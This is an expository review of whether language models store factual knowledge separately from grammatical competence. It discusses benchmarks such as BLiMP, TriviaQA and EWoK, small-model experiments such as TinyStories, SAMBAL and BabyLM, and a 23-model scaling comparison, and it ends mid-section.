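# Where language models store facts, and whether grammar is stored separately

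## The claim and what would test it

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Even small models produce grammatical English, but when asked who wrote a certain novel, they often name the wrong author. Larger models get more such questions right. Many people conclude from this that grammar takes up little room in a model, so the extra parameters (the numbers that make up the network) in larger models must hold facts.

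The observation about facts is well supported. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained four sizes of Google's T5 model to answer trivia questions with no document to consult, a task they called closed-book question answering. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers a network adjusts in training. The model with 220 million parameters scored 29.1 percent, the one with 770 million scored 35.9, the one with 3 billion scored 43.4, and the one with 11 billion scored 50.1.

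*NanoKnow* (2026), a study of a family of small models called nanochat, found the same upward trend and interprets it as evidence that larger models "memorize more of their training data". Another of its results seems to support that interpretation. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, every model improved by a large margin, and the relative gain shrank as the models grew. This suggests that the small models could find an answer in a passage reasonably well, and that without the passage they failed mostly because they hadn't memorized the answer.

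Still, a rising quiz score describes only how a model behaves. To infer from it that the added parameters hold facts, we also need some idea of what parameters do inside the model.

### How a transformer chooses a word

A model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual number at 50,000 to 200,000. Given the text so far, the model assigns each token a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. For "Cats sleep here", with each word as one token, that is

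$$P(\text{Cats sleep here})=P(\text{Cats})\times P(\text{sleep}\mid\text{Cats})\times P(\text{here}\mid\text{Cats sleep})$$

where the bar means "given the text so far".

An experimenter can therefore compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences without asking it a question. Several of the tests below work this way.

During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The parameters stay fixed after training, whereas the network computes activations afresh for every input. Barolo illustrates this with the word "bank". The model starts from the same stored list of parameters whether the sentence is about a river or a deposit, but the surrounding words affect the later computations, so the two occurrences end up with very different activations. The inference about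 size concerns parameters, while much of the research on where models store things examines activations.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of blocks, and each block has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions: at each position it computes how much weight to give the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted sum of what it finds there, and adds the result to the current position. The MLP layer, which researchers often describe as the store of facts, then transforms every position separately. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, it computes

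$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=g(xW_{\mathrm{in}})\,W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

where $x$ is the list of activations at one position, $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ are matrices of parameters, and $g$ is a simple non-linear function. Attention has parameter matrices of its own. Nothing in the design reserves a place for facts or a place for grammar, so if a model does keep them apart, it has come to do so in training.

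In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", grammar requires a singular verb after "The capital of Australia", so a model should rank "is" above "are". After "is", grammar allows many words, including "Canberra", "Sydney", "large" and "where", but not "sleeps". Choosing "Canberra" over "Sydney" requires a fact, since both are names of cities and a model that has only learned which names tend to occur near "Australia" may well rank "Sydney" higher. After "The capital of", neither grammar nor any fact favours "Australia" over "Peru"; the choice depends on the topic of the text. To predict well, a model has to learn about topic, style and much else, and these compete for the same parameters.

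### Knowing the language and knowing the world

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard version of the distinction between formal and functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities. For example, English speakers know that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, and that "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" needs "are" even though the nearest noun, "bedroom", is singular. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world. Here, grammatical competence means the sentence-level part of formal competence, which is the ability to tell well-formed sentences from ill-formed ones and to produce well-formed ones, whether or not they are true.

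The distinction comes from studies of people. Some patients with global aphasia have lost nearly all language but can still play chess and do arithmetic. Patients with semantic dementia can still speak but may no longer know that pumpkins are typically orange. This is good evidence that human brains separate language from other knowledge and reasoning, but it isn't evidence about transformers. Mahowald and colleagues propose that models would need or benefit from separate mechanisms, and they note that current models show no clear spatial separation between processing syntax and processing meaning.

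Facts are also only one part of functional competence. Mahowald and colleagues divide it into formal reasoning, world knowledge, situation modelling (keeping track of who and what is where as a story goes on) and social reasoning. World knowledge includes common sense, such as knowing how a lemon tastes, as well as quiz-style facts. A large model may beat a small one on any of these, so doing better on tasks other than grammar does not mean that it knows more facts.

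The line between grammar and facts is unclear in places. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words as formal knowledge and general conceptual knowledge as functional. That is sensible, but it is hard to see how anything could know what "capital" means while knowing nothing about governments. Idiosyncratic phrases are also hard to classify. English forbids "a days" but allows "a beautiful five days in New York", and speakers learn thousands of such constructions, many of them probably one at a time, as they learn facts. If a model also stores them individually, part of grammar could take as much storage as trivia. Selectional restrictions, which limit the kinds of noun a verb accepts, are another borderline case, and the most widely used test of grammar includes them.

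### Three tests

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) built that test from minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one feature, with only one being grammatical. An example is "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model passes if it gives the first a higher probability. The test has 67 types of pair, with 1,000 examples of each. Guessing scores 50 percent, and individual human judges scored 88.6 percent. A script fills the sentences with words from a list, so some are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Both sentences in a pair are equally odd, though, so world knowledge should not affect which one the model prefers.

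The test pairs mostly separate grammar from facts about the world, but there are exceptions. One type of pair contrasts "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" with "Rose wasn't boasting Mark". The second sentence could be bad because of a rule about the verb or because of what boasting is. Warstadt and colleagues point out that "boast" can take an object, as in "the spa boasts ten pools". Other pairs depend on stereotyped links between names and genders, and it is a fact about the world that Mark is usually a man's name.

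BLiMP also supplies the evidence about grammar for the inference. Warstadt and colleagues tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 117 million to 1,558 million parameters, and all of them scored about 84 percent. They concluded that more parameters were unlikely to help and that the amount of training text mattered more. The result doesn't show how far below 117 million parameters a model could go before its grammar failed. The models also still had grammar to learn. On restrictions about where question words can move, which rule out "Which is John fixing bikes?", the 774-million version scored 70.6 against 84.9 for people.

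The usual test for facts is TriviaQA, for which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected some 95,000 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. A typical question asks who wrote the novel *The Eagle Has Landed* (Jack Higgins). They designed the dataset as a reading test and supplied about six documents with each question. Roberts and colleagues left out the documents to test factual recall, which means giving a correct fact with no source text in the prompt. Because the model has to produce the answer, guessing scores close to zero, which makes TriviaQA scores hard to compare with BLiMP scores. A model at 84 on BLiMP is near the human score, while a model at 29 on TriviaQA has much more room to improve. Some of the contrast between a flat grammar curve and a steep trivia curve may therefore come from the tests.

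EWoK (*Elements of World Knowledge*; Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) measures something in between. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali. If Ali turns left, the piano is on his right, and if he turns right, it is on his left. Each conclusion fits only one opening, so a model cannot pass by favouring whichever sentence is more common in its training text. The benchmark has 4,374 such items in 11 domains, from social relations to the properties of materials, and guessing again scores 50 percent. Ivanova and colleagues use plausibility as a stand-in for factual accuracy, but it is a loose one, since no text records the position of Ali's piano. The item tests whether a model can work out what turning does, and a model could hold every answer in TriviaQA and still fail it. A rising EWoK score is therefore weak support for the idea that added parameters hold facts.

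### Four claims that travel together

The inference contains at least four claims, and evidence for one often gets counted as evidence for the rest.

Even if the cost claim is true and grammatical competence needs few parameters, the growth claim, that the parameters a larger model adds go mostly to facts, does not follow. They might go to reasoning, style, other languages, or nothing much. What they hold depends on the training text, as *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) illustrates using the LAMA test. LAMA, introduced by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), turns facts into sentences with a gap ("Dante was born in ___") and counts a fact as known if the model fills the gap correctly. Petroni and colleagues regard the score as a lower bound, since a different wording might have drawn out the answer. Ordinary models with 135 million, 1.7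 billion and 3 billion parameters scored 12.5, 34.7 and 40.3 percent, while models of the same sizes trained on anonymised text scored 0.7, 3.9 and 3.8 percent. The largest model trained on anonymised text recalled fewer facts than an ordinary model less than a twentieth of its size, so its additional parameters were not holding the facts in that test.

Even if the growth claim is true, the location claim, that facts sit in identifiable parameters different from those that serve grammar, does not follow. A model could gain mostly facts as it grows without storing them separately, because a single parameter can contribute to many facts and to verb agreement at the same time. Roberts and colleagues, whose growth curve is as clear as any, wrote that their model "distributes knowledge in its parameters in an inexplicable way".

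The separation claim is that facts can be removed or moved elsewhere while grammar stays intact. The location claim doesn't establish this, because grammar may depend on the parameters that hold the facts. In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total that later blocks read. Parameters that serve grammar in a late block have adapted in training to activations that the fact-holding parameters helped to produce, so deleting the facts changes the input those grammar parameters receive. Engineers can also build a model with a separate memory for facts. If its grammar stays intact when the memory is removed, the separation claim holds for that model, but this would not show that an ordinary transformer keeps facts and grammar in separate parameters.

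### What each method can reach

*Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) sorts the research on models' knowledge of syntax into behavioural, probing and interventional studies, and research on their knowledge of facts can be sorted the same way.

In scaling comparisons, researchers give the same behavioural test to models of different sizes and see which scores change. These comparisons bear on the cost claim and the growth claim, but not on the other two. The most direct evidence on the cost claim comes from very small models, such as those trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. Evidence on the growth claim is harder to interpret, because a score measures what a model can produce and not what it has stored. Roberts and colleagues trained their 11-billion-parameter T5 for another 100,000 steps on Wikipedia sentences with names and dates blanked out,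 and its TriviaQA score rose from 50.1 to 60.5 with no added parameters. Either the model had room to store more, or it already held some of those answers and could not produce them, and the score alone doesn't show which.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. If it succeeds at a given layer, the information is present there in some form. This is only weak evidence for the location claim, because the model may not use that information and because the probe reads activations rather than parameters.

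Ablation means disabling part of a model and measuring which abilities decline. It can help test both where facts are stored and whether grammar is stored separately, provided the experimenter measures grammar and factual recall together. If disabling a layer halves a model's trivia score, the result is uninformative until someone checks whether the model can still choose correctly between "disgust" and "disgusts" in a sentence.

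Model editing changes a few parameters or activations to alter one output, such as the city where a model places a landmark. A successful edit shows that the edited values can control the answer. This partly supports the location claim, but changing values somewhere other than where the model stored the fact can sometimes alter the output too. If the model's grammar remains intact after the edit, that is also some evidence for separation, but only for that fact. Neither editing nor this kind of ablation measures how many parameters facts take up in total, so neither can establish the growth claim.

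## Very small models trained on simple stories and on grammatical nonsense

The belief that language models need few parameters to learn grammar comes largely from an experiment with children's stories. In 2023, models with about 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely write more than a few words of coherent English. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether English was too complex for a network of that size, or whether such networks had too much else to learn. A model trained on Wikipedia has to learn a great many facts along with the language, which might leave too little capacity for the language itself. To find out, they made a training set that required very little knowledge.

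### Stories for three-year-olds

For each story, a program picked one verb, one noun and one adjective at random from a list of about 1,500 basic words. One of OpenAI's large models (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) then wrote a few paragraphs that used all three and otherwise kept to words a three-year-old would know. Some prompts also asked for a feature such as dialogue or a plot twist. The words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", with a request for a bad ending, produced a story about a girl named Lily whose roof falls in on her decorations during a storm. Without the random words, the large models tended to write very similar stories.

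Eldan and Li trained models on these stories, from about 1 million parameters to roughly 80 million. They then wrote about 50 story openings, most of which stopped in mid-sentence, and had each model finish every opening ten times. GPT-4 marked the endings out of ten, as a teacher would, for grammar, for consistency with the opening and for creativity. These are the average marks for models with eight transformer blocks, with two much larger models for comparison:

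| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 1 million parameters | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| TinyStories, 2.5 million | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| TinyStories, 8.3 million | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| TinyStories, 28 million | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

Eldan and Li concluded that relatively small models can master grammar, while consistency and creativity emerge only at a larger size. That seems right for creativity, where none of their models scored above 7.13, but the figures for consistency are less clear. GPT-4 gave its own grammar only 8.75, so the scores do not all have the same ceiling. Eldan and Li therefore also calculated how far each model had moved from the lowest score in their results towards GPT-4's. At 1 million parameters, the model had covered 41 percent of that distance for grammar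 and 27 percent for consistency. The figures were 66 and 62 percent at 2.5 million parameters, 77 and 75 percent at 8.3 million, and 91 and 87 percent at 28 million. Wider models added little to either. Grammar is therefore well ahead in the smallest model, but the two then rise almost together, and grammar keeps improving up to 28 million parameters.

GPT-4's grammar mark also measures grammar only loosely. In one story opening, a girl named Lucy is stuck at the top of a wall after her ladder falls. In the 2.5-million-parameter model's ending, Lucy wants to "get out of the ladder", and she and a park ranger climb up the ladder until they reach the bottom. The sentences are well formed, but GPT-4 gave the ending 5 out of 10 for grammar, apparently because it made no sense. GPT-2's marks also seem to depend on more than grammar. Its smallest version got 5.40 for grammar and its 774-million-parameter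 version 6.43, although the two had done about equally well on BLiMP. GPT-2 had also been trained on web pages, so children's stories were unlike most of its training text.

A more serious limitation is that Eldan and Li cut vocabulary and subject matter along with the facts, so their models are fluent only within a narrow range of words and topics. The models used only the 10,000 most common tokens, where GPT-2 uses about 50,000. A model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. In the 1-million-parameter model each list has 64 numbers, so the vocabulary takes up about 640,000 of the parameters. GPT-2's vocabulary would have needed more than 3 million with lists of the same length. The model's small size is therefore partly due to its limited vocabulary rather than to grammar needing few parameters.

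As Quanta Magazine's article on the project explained, a model that writes coherent children's stories still has to learn facts about the world and keep track of characters, though simpler ones. Given a prompt saying that Alice was so tired when she got home that "she went", the TinyStories model with 2.5 million parameters continued "to bed", while the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 continued "outside". The 1-million-parameter model failed every factual prompt of this kind, and a 33-million-parameter model answered most of them. In this small world, then, facts also took few parameters to learn. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can write well about a narrow range of things, but it's weak evidence that grammar takes fewer parameters than facts.

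A post about *TinyStories* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, drew a larger conclusion from the suggestion that breadth of knowledge was overwhelming small models. If this was true, the post said, there might be ways to drastically cut the cost of training large ones.

### Grammatical nonsense

A cleaner test would keep the sentence structures of ordinary text and remove only the meaning. In 1957, Noam Chomsky offered "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an example of a sentence that is grammatical but meaningless. *Emergence of Syntax Needs Minimal Supervision* (2020) states the principle behind his example, which is that one can give the rules of well-formedness without referring to meaning. In *Learning syntax without semantics*, Winston and Kolter (2026) turned this principle into a training method and produced a corpus of sentences like Chomsky's.

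The SAMBAL method takes ordinary text and systematically replaces the content words (the nouns, verbs and other words that carry the subject matter) while preserving the grammatical structure. As a made-up example, suppose the original sentence is "The nurse has washed the cups".

- "The" and "has" stay where they are, because they belong to the structure.
- "Nurse" can become another singular noun, such as "theorem". A plural would clash with "has".
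- "Washed" can become another participle that takes an object, such as "eaten". "Slept" would break the sentence.
- "Cups" can become another plural noun, such as "clouds".

The resulting sentence is "The theorem has eaten the clouds". A model trained on millions of words of such text can still learn that "has" goes with a singular subject, because the replacements preserve that pattern. It has little chance to learn that nurses wash things and theorems don't, because the words around a noun no longer depend on its meaning.

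The notes released with the models, *GPT-BERT (SAMBAL)* (2026), describe the nonsense model and a closely matched ordinary one. Both use GPT-BERT, a design for small training sets in which the model learns to predict the next token and to fill in blanks. Both have 12 blocks, the same vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and a training corpus of 10 million words. The only difference is that the ordinary model was trained on the text as it was before SAMBAL replaced anything. This removes the main problem with TinyStories, where the text became simpler and less informative at the same time.

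Winston and Kolter found that the nonsense models performed comparably to ordinary ones on BLiMP and SyntaxGym. The SyntaxGym tests are modelled on experiments with human readers and check whether a model assigns a word a lower probability where grammar forbids it. On EWoK, the test of basic world knowledge, the nonsense models scored at chance.

They also tested the models on items that set grammar against plausibility. One item might pair "The sandwiches eat the girl", which is grammatical but absurd, with "The girl eat the sandwiches", which makes sense but has the wrong verb form. Ordinary models preferred the plausible sentence, and nonsense models preferred the grammatical one. So when an ordinary model fails a grammar item, it may have learned the rule but given more weight to plausibility. The nonsense models' activations also reflected sentence structure more, and particular words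 less, than the ordinary models' did.

When training text was scarce, a 5-million-parameter model trained on grammatical nonsense matched a 30-million-parameter ordinary model trained on the same amount of data. The other 25 million parameters may have held knowledge of the world, or the larger model may have had more parameters than it could use with so little text. In the second case, an ordinary model with 5 million parameters might have come close to the larger one too.

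Winston and Kolter then tried adding knowledge to the nonsense models. They reported that the models adapted rapidly to a new domain after minimal exposure, and suggested that one could build a model with a command of grammar and supply only the facts one wants it to have. To adapt the models to new domains, including the medical research database PubMed, they used LoRA, a technique that freezes a model's existing parameters and trains small extra matrices alongside them, but they also let the token lists change. Removing the extra matrices and restoring the old token lists brings back the original grammatical model, so part of the separation claim holds by design for a model built this way. Winston and Kolter chose the best version of each adapted model by how well it predicted unseen text from the domain, but a model can get better at predicting medical prose without being able to recall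 a particular medical fact.

### Competition models on 10 to 100 million words

The BabyLM challenge is a useful check on these results because its entrants train small models on small amounts of ordinary text. The annual competition, now in its fourth year, limits training text to 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another (BabyLM, 2026). Chinchilla, a large model from 2022, was trained on 1.4 trillion words, which the organisers put at well over 10,000 for every word a 13-year-old has heard. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard 100-million-word corpus. About three quarters of it is speech to children, children's books and film subtitles, and another 15 million words come from Wikipedia in simple English. Entrants may use models of any size, but they may not go through the text more than ten times.

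*Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) gives scores from the leaderboard of the 10-million-word track as it stood on 21 July 2026. The model it introduces reuses its blocks several times over to save parameters. The bottom row shows what guessing would score:

| Model | Parameters | BLiMP | EWoK | COMPS | Entity tracking | GlobalPIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | 124 million | 65.23 | 50.63 | 51.81 | 19.10 | 35.09 |
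| GPT-BERT baseline | 31 million | 71.66 | 49.49 | – | – | – |
| Looped GPT-BERT | 12 million | 71.19 | 49.10 | 51.01 | 15.78 | 34.67 |
| Guessing | – | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 37.5 |

All three models were trained on ordinary text, and the smallest does about as well on grammar as one with two and a half times its parameters and better than one with ten times as many. At 10 million words, the number of parameters does not limit grammar, even when the training text contains no nonsense. Reusing blocks adds computation, so this is not quite the same as making a model smaller. Still, the result makes the match between the 5-million- and 30-million-parameter models less striking.

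Ordinary models in the EWoK column also score at chance, so the nonsense models' chance score is weaker evidence that SAMBAL removed knowledge from their training text. Winston and Kolter's ordinary models, trained on a different 10-million-word corpus, may have done somewhat better, but probably not by much. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) presents a model that ranked sixth on EWoK among the 127 entries in this track, with a score of 52.93, and eighth on BLiMP, with 72.34. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats EWoK as a supplementary measure because its scores appear noisier. A model could score 50 on EWoK because the knowledge was removed from its training text, or because 10 million words were too few to learn it from. The items that set grammar against plausibility are better evidence that SAMBAL removed something,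 because the ordinary models had evidently learned what was plausible in those items and the nonsense models had not.

The remaining columns complicate the usual summary that small models have grammar and lack facts. COMPS tests whether a model infers that a newly named kind of animal has the properties of its category. Entity tracking tests whether a model can tell what is in a box after someone has moved things around, with five answers to choose from. GlobalPIQA tests everyday physical common sense, and *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) calculates that guessing scores 37.5 on it, because questions with four options and questions with two each count for half the score. The small models score near or below chance on all three tests. Entity tracking requires no stored facts, since the text gives every move, so a larger model's gains on it would not support the growth claim.

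With 100 million words, both kinds of score rise. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* gives 59.54 as the highest EWoK score in that track. For English BLiMP, *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives a best score of 80.75 in the competition's multilingual track in May 2026, from a model trained on about 100 million words. The comparison is rough because these are different models, and some are much larger than the models trained on 10 million words. But it suggests that small models' poor scores on world knowledge are partly due to how little text they were trained on, and the amount of text needed for each ability is a separate question from the number of parameters.

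### From nonsense back to ordinary text

The nonsense models support the claim that grammar takes few parameters, for the constructions that the tests cover. A few million parameters are enough to learn as much grammar as a considerably larger model learns from the same text. But the competition entries trained on 10 million words score at best in the low 70s or a little above, against 88.6 for individual people, and the grammar they miss may be the part that takes the most parameters. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review that gathers BLiMP scores from 25 papers, finds median scores above 85 percent for every kind of agreement. Where syntax meets meaning, most medians are below 75. These weaker categories include the rules for what a verb can combine with and for words like "ever", which usually need a negation or a question nearby.

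Training on nonsense also seems most likely to do harm in those places. A corpus where theorems eat clouds doesn't show that "eat" normally takes a living subject, and BLiMP counts some restrictions of that kind as grammar. A model trained on nonsense could lose points there, gain them on agreement, where meaning is only a distraction, and end up with the same average as an ordinary model. Similar averages therefore don't show that the two models have learned the same grammar.

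Winston and Kolter show that a network can learn grammar without facts when its training text lacks those facts. This may not carry over to ordinary models, which learn both at once and can use each to help predict the other. Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, replaced the content words of English passages with invented strings and asked large models to translate the result back. From "At the ghybe of the swuint", a model recovered "At the start of the story", and many of the translations came close to the original text. Function words and word endings carry much information about meaning, and models trained on ordinary text evidently use it. This gives some reason to expect that grammar and knowledge share machinery in such models, although a model could also store them separately and combine them late.

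Winston and Kolter write that ordinary models learn grammar and world knowledge together, "with no way to separate the two afterward", and they offer SAMBAL as a remedy. So it would be odd to cite their work as evidence that a model trained on ordinary text has a grammar part and a facts part. But their experiments don't prove that such a model lacks separate parts. When it prefers a plausible sentence to a grammatical one, the same parameters may handle both grammar and facts, or one set may favour the grammatical sentence and be outweighed by another that favours the plausible one. The final probability would look the same in either case.

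## Grammar and trivia scores across 23 models of different sizes

Very small models can learn a good deal of grammar, but it takes a comparison across sizes to show what a larger model gains from its extra parameters. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) compared 23 open models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from seven families, including Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo-2. The models ranged from 135 million to about 32 billion parameters. The researchers wanted to support the idea of a compact model that is good with language and gets its facts from outside tools.

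### Three composite scores

They combined their tests into three scores:

- Linguistic competence has three equal parts: BLiMP, a vocabulary test and a group of meaning tests. The vocabulary test, Word-in-Context, asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The meaning tests ask whether one sentence follows from another, or whether two questions amount to the same question.
- External factual knowledge is mostly reading. In its five tests, the prompt contains the passage or situation that the model needs.
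- Internal factual knowledge averages TriviaQA, without documents, with three scores from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions.

All three scores rose with size. For each one, Collado-Montañez and colleagues fitted a straight line against the logarithm of size:

$$\text{score}=a+b\,\ln(\text{number of parameters})$$

The slope $b$ was 0.059 for internal facts and 0.029 for linguistic competence. The base of the logarithm isn't stated, but the natural logarithm fits the reported scores. With that base, doubling a model's size adds $b\ln 2$, or about 4 points out of 100 for facts and 2 for language. Size accounted for 81 percent of the variation in the facts score and about half in the language score.

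They also sorted the models into six small, eleven medium and six large ones and compared the groups with Mann-Whitney tests, which are based on how often a model from one group outscores a model from the other. For linguistic competence, the large model scored higher in 33 of the 36 possible pairs of a small and a large model. If size made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 1.5 percent of the time, which is below the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. The large models were significantly better than the small ones on all three scores, but none of the differences between medium and large models was significant, with p-values of 0.078 for internal facts, 0.062 for linguistic competence and 0.591 for reading.

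Collado-Montañez and colleagues conclude that linguistic ability levels off at moderate model sizes while factual knowledge keeps growing. Their significance tests don't support that contrast, since the step from medium to large models came slightly closer to significance for language than for facts. With groups this small, a real improvement can easily fail to reach significance. The average linguistic score also rises more from the medium group to the large one (63.9 to 70.4) than from the small group to the medium one (61.4 to 63.9), which doesn't fit a plateau.

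Their summary figures also don't all match their table of scores. They report that when they split the models at the median size, the larger ones did 39.50 percent better on internal facts, 18.29 percent better on language and 8.47 percent better on reading. The table gives 43 to 48 percent for facts, 11 to 12 for language and 8 to 9 for reading, depending on where one puts the median model, the 6-billion-parameter Yi-1.5. Weighting every language test equally gives a language figure near 18 percent, so they may have used a different average there. The recalculated gap between facts and language is wider than the one they report, which would help their case if the composites measured what their names suggest.

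### Two families side by side

The appendix gives the score on each test, which makes a cleaner comparison possible. Models from different families differ in their training text as well as their size, while those within a family usually have more in common. The table shows two families that cover a wide range of sizes, with all scores in percent:

| Model | BLiMP | Meaning tests | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
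| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 82.2 | 59.0 | 37.6 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 81.8 | 71.9 | 62.6 |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion | 81.0 | 75.1 | 66.8 |
| OLMo-2, 32 billion | 81.2 | 74.3 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 81.8 | 55.3 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5 | 66.0 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 72.7 | 72.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 82.3 | 76.8 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 83.2 | 78.0 | 59.6 |
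| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 82.9 | 80.7 | 61.7 |

The BLiMP grammar score falls by a point from the smallest OLMo-2 model to the largest, while the TriviaQA score almost doubles. In Qwen2.5, the BLiMP score rises by a point and the TriviaQA score rises nearly fivefold. The pattern is the same across the full set of models. The eleven smallest average 80.3 on BLiMP and 28.6 on TriviaQA, and the eleven largest average 80.7 and 53.5 (excluding the median-sized model).

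This gives much stronger evidence than the composites do that adding parameters does little for the kind of grammar BLiMP measures. Like the GPT-2 scores, it can't show how few parameters a model needs for grammar, because the smallest model in the study, SmolLM2 with 135 million, already scores 79.1.

BLiMP scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to size. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scores about 10 points below the models on either side of it, and the 9-billion-parameter Yi-1.5 scores 70.5, well below the tiny SmolLM2. These models probably don't know less grammar than others a fraction of their size. Collado-Montañez and colleagues give no explanation, but something in the training or the test set-up evidently affects the scores, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one model knows more grammar than another.

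Trivia scores have the same problem on a larger scale. Falcon3 with 10 billion parameters gets 18.9 percent on TriviaQA, half the score of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2, though it ranks second of the 23 models on reading and third on linguistic competence. Perhaps its training text contained less of what quiz writers ask about, or perhaps it stored more answers than it gave in a form the scoring program accepted. We can't tell which from the score alone. Within the Falcon3 family, trivia still improves with size, from 3.0 percent at 1 billion parameters to 11.1 at 7 billion and 18.9 at 10 billion.

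### Floors and ceilings

Because guessing already earns 50 percent on BLiMP, raw scores overstate what a model knows. One standard correction assumes that a model knows a fraction $k$ of the items and guesses on the rest. On a test with two choices, its score is then

$$s=k+\frac{1-k}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=2s-1$$

By this measure, a BLiMP score of 82 percent means that the model gets 64 percent of the pairs right without guessing. The correction makes little difference to the comparison within families, because a flat trend stays flat, but it greatly changes the percentage gains in the composites. Guessing on every part of the linguistic score would give about 48. The smaller models average 61.5 and the larger ones 68.8, a gain of 12 percent in the raw scores but 54 percent in the part above guessing. Guessing would also earn some points on the internal facts score, since some TruthfulQA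 questions are multiple choice. We can therefore tell very little about which ability grew more by comparing the percentage gains of the two composites.

BLiMP also leaves less room for improvement than TriviaQA. The best BLiMP score among the 23 models is 83.2, about 5 points below the average individual judge in the study by Warstadt and colleagues, and 13 points below the 96.4 percent they got by taking the majority vote of 20 judges. The smallest Qwen2.5 scored 87 points below the maximum on TriviaQA.

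TriviaQA scores also have a ceiling, which affects the growth claim. The largest OLMo-2 has about 22 times as many parameters as the smallest but only twice the trivia score. It may have stored far more than twice as many facts, most of them too obscure for a quiz, or many of the added parameters may serve other purposes. Researchers need a measure of capacity, such as bits per parameter, rather than a quiz score to find out how much a model has stored.

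TruthfulQA is an even worse guide to stored facts, and it supplies three of the four scores in the internal composite. For one of these scores, the model writes answers and the testing program measures how much their wording overlaps with that of reference answers. Qwen2.5 gets 3.6 percent on this score at 0.5 billion parameters, 36.4 at 3 billion, 6.1 at 7 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. Differences in stored facts can't plausibly explain this pattern. The score puts the 3-billion-parameter model ahead of the 7-billion one on the internal composite, although the larger model answers more trivia questions correctly. A model that repeats a popular misconception may also have stored the correct answer but assigned the misconception a higher probability.

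### What else improves with size

The linguistic composite rises with model size mainly because larger models are better at judging what follows from a sentence and whether two questions match. Almost none of the rise comes from grammar. With the median model left out again, the larger models beat the smaller ones by 0.4 points on BLiMP (the grammar test), 5.5 on Word-in-Context and 15.8 on the tests of meaning. Part of the gain on the tests of meaning may come from understanding the task better, since the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 37 percent on question matching, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

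Collado-Montañez and colleagues conclude that reading stops improving past a certain model size, but this apparent plateau is largely due to one test, MultiRC, which asks questions about short paragraphs. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5, the MultiRC score drops from 39.6 to 13.8, while the average of the other four reading tests rises from 64.2 to 84.1. In OLMo-2, MultiRC drops from 56.0 to 26.3 and the other four rise from 72.2 to 85.2. Without MultiRC, reading clearly improves with size. The drop probably has more to do with how the test collects answers than with reading. Three models, two Llamas and a Falcon3, have exactly the same MultiRC score, 57.20, which would make sense if each gave the same reply to every item.

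These gains weaken the growth claim. Larger models recall more trivia, but they also draw better inferences and get more out of a passage, and the scores don't show how the added parameters divide among these abilities. The abilities may not be fully separate. In *NanoKnow*, models of every size did better on questions whose answers appeared in their training text than on questions whose answers did not, even with a passage in the prompt. Those questions may have been easier, but stored facts may also help a model understand a passage.

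### Grammar that large models still get wrong

Models are nearly perfect on some of BLiMP's types of sentence pair and fail others, so an average of 82 doesn't mean they have solved grammar. The flat BLiMP line has nonetheless encouraged the view that models solve grammar at small sizes and that further growth improves only other abilities.

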